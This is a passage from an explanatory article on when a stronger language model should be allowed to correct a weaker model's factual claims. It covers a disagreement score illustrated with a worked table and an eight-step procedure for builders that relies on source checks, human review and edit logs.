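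score = chance that the strong model disagrees with the weak answer − chance that two answers from the strong model disagree with each other

The subtraction stops the program from calling a strong model that is only guessing. Suppose the weak model gives November 2020 as the date of Teixeira's citizenship, and someone samples the strong model ten times.

| Strong model's ten answers | Disagreement with the weak answer | Disagreement with itself | Score |
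|---|---|---|---|
| Nine say 2023, one says 2019 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Ten different dates, none of them 2020 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Four say 2020, three 2023, two 2019, one 2021 | 0.6 | 0.78 | −0.18 |
| All say 2023 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Noorani and colleagues train two small predictors to estimate these quantities, so the program can decide whether to use the strong model without querying it first. They tested the method on online shopping, software tools, maths, database queries and programming, and it beat the other methods that used no truth labels. In a comparison that estimated each score from many samples, it even beat choosing questions by how likely the weak answer was to be wrong, as long as no more than 40% of the questions could go to the strong model. Knowing that the weak model is wrong doesn't show whether the strong one would do better. When the strong model struggled, subtracting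 its self-disagreement made almost no difference.

A builder could have the corrector leave the generator's claim unchanged when this score is high. A negative score means the corrector's answer is more likely to be right than another attempt by the generator, as in the row where the corrector's date is also the generator's most common one. But in that case, a vote among the generator's own answers would have produced the same date without a corrector.

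The last row shows a more serious limit. November 2023 is wrong, but the score is at its maximum because the generator repeats the error every time. A method that judges claims by the stronger model can't show that the weaker one was right. It can prevent a lot of damage, but it leaves the generator's confident errors in place, and only a document or a better-informed person is likely to reveal them.

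### A procedure for builders

The following procedure starts from the assumption that the generator is right and makes the corrector earn each change.

1. Estimate the costs for each type of claim: an error left in place, a true claim lost, a true claim made false, a search, and a person's time. Count an error that the corrector introduces as worse than one it leaves.

2. Run the corrector on answers known to be true. Take them from the generator that the corrector will work with, and have people confirm every claim. Any edit that changes a claim's meaning then counts as damage. The set has to be large. For a generator with 98% precision and a corrector that repairs 30% of errors, the break-even damage rate is about 0.6%, and it takes at least 490 true claims without a single breakage to be reasonably sure of staying below that.

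3. Run it on ordinary answers with labelled claims. Record every disagreement and who was right, separately for dates, names, doses and so on. This measures the split between generator, corrector and neither directly, with no need to assume that errors are independent. Permit rewriting only for the types and sources of evidence where the corrector wins clearly. Few types are likely to qualify from memory alone.

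4. In use, have the corrector answer the question behind each claim before it sees the claim. If the answers match, leave the claim, unless an error would be so costly that even agreed claims need a source. Don't let the corrector change what the answer attributes to someone else, or use its memory to correct events after its cutoff.

5. If the answers differ, search. Rewrite only if a current page about the right subject states the replacement, and the record from step 3 favours the corrector when it has that kind of evidence. With a strong generator, ask for a second page that doesn't copy the first. Then check any sentence that depends on the changed detail.

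6. If the search settles nothing, ask the generator the same question several times in new conversations, without mentioning the objection. If it keeps giving the original answer, leave the claim. If its answers vary, flag, hedge or delete the claim, whichever costs least for that type. Don't replace it with the corrector's guess.

7. Pass the claim to a person if an error would be too costly for any of these options, and show that person the original wording, the proposed change and the evidence. If there are more such claims than people can check, start with those where an error would do the most harm.

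8. Keep the original text and a log of every edit, and repeat steps 2 and 3 whenever the generator, the corrector, the search tool or the mix of topics changes. Reset any deletion cut-off at the same time. An improved generator needs this test as much as a worse one would. A corrector that is 97% reliable with a source wins 76% of its disputes with a generator that is right 90% of the time, but only 39% once the generator is right 98% of the time.
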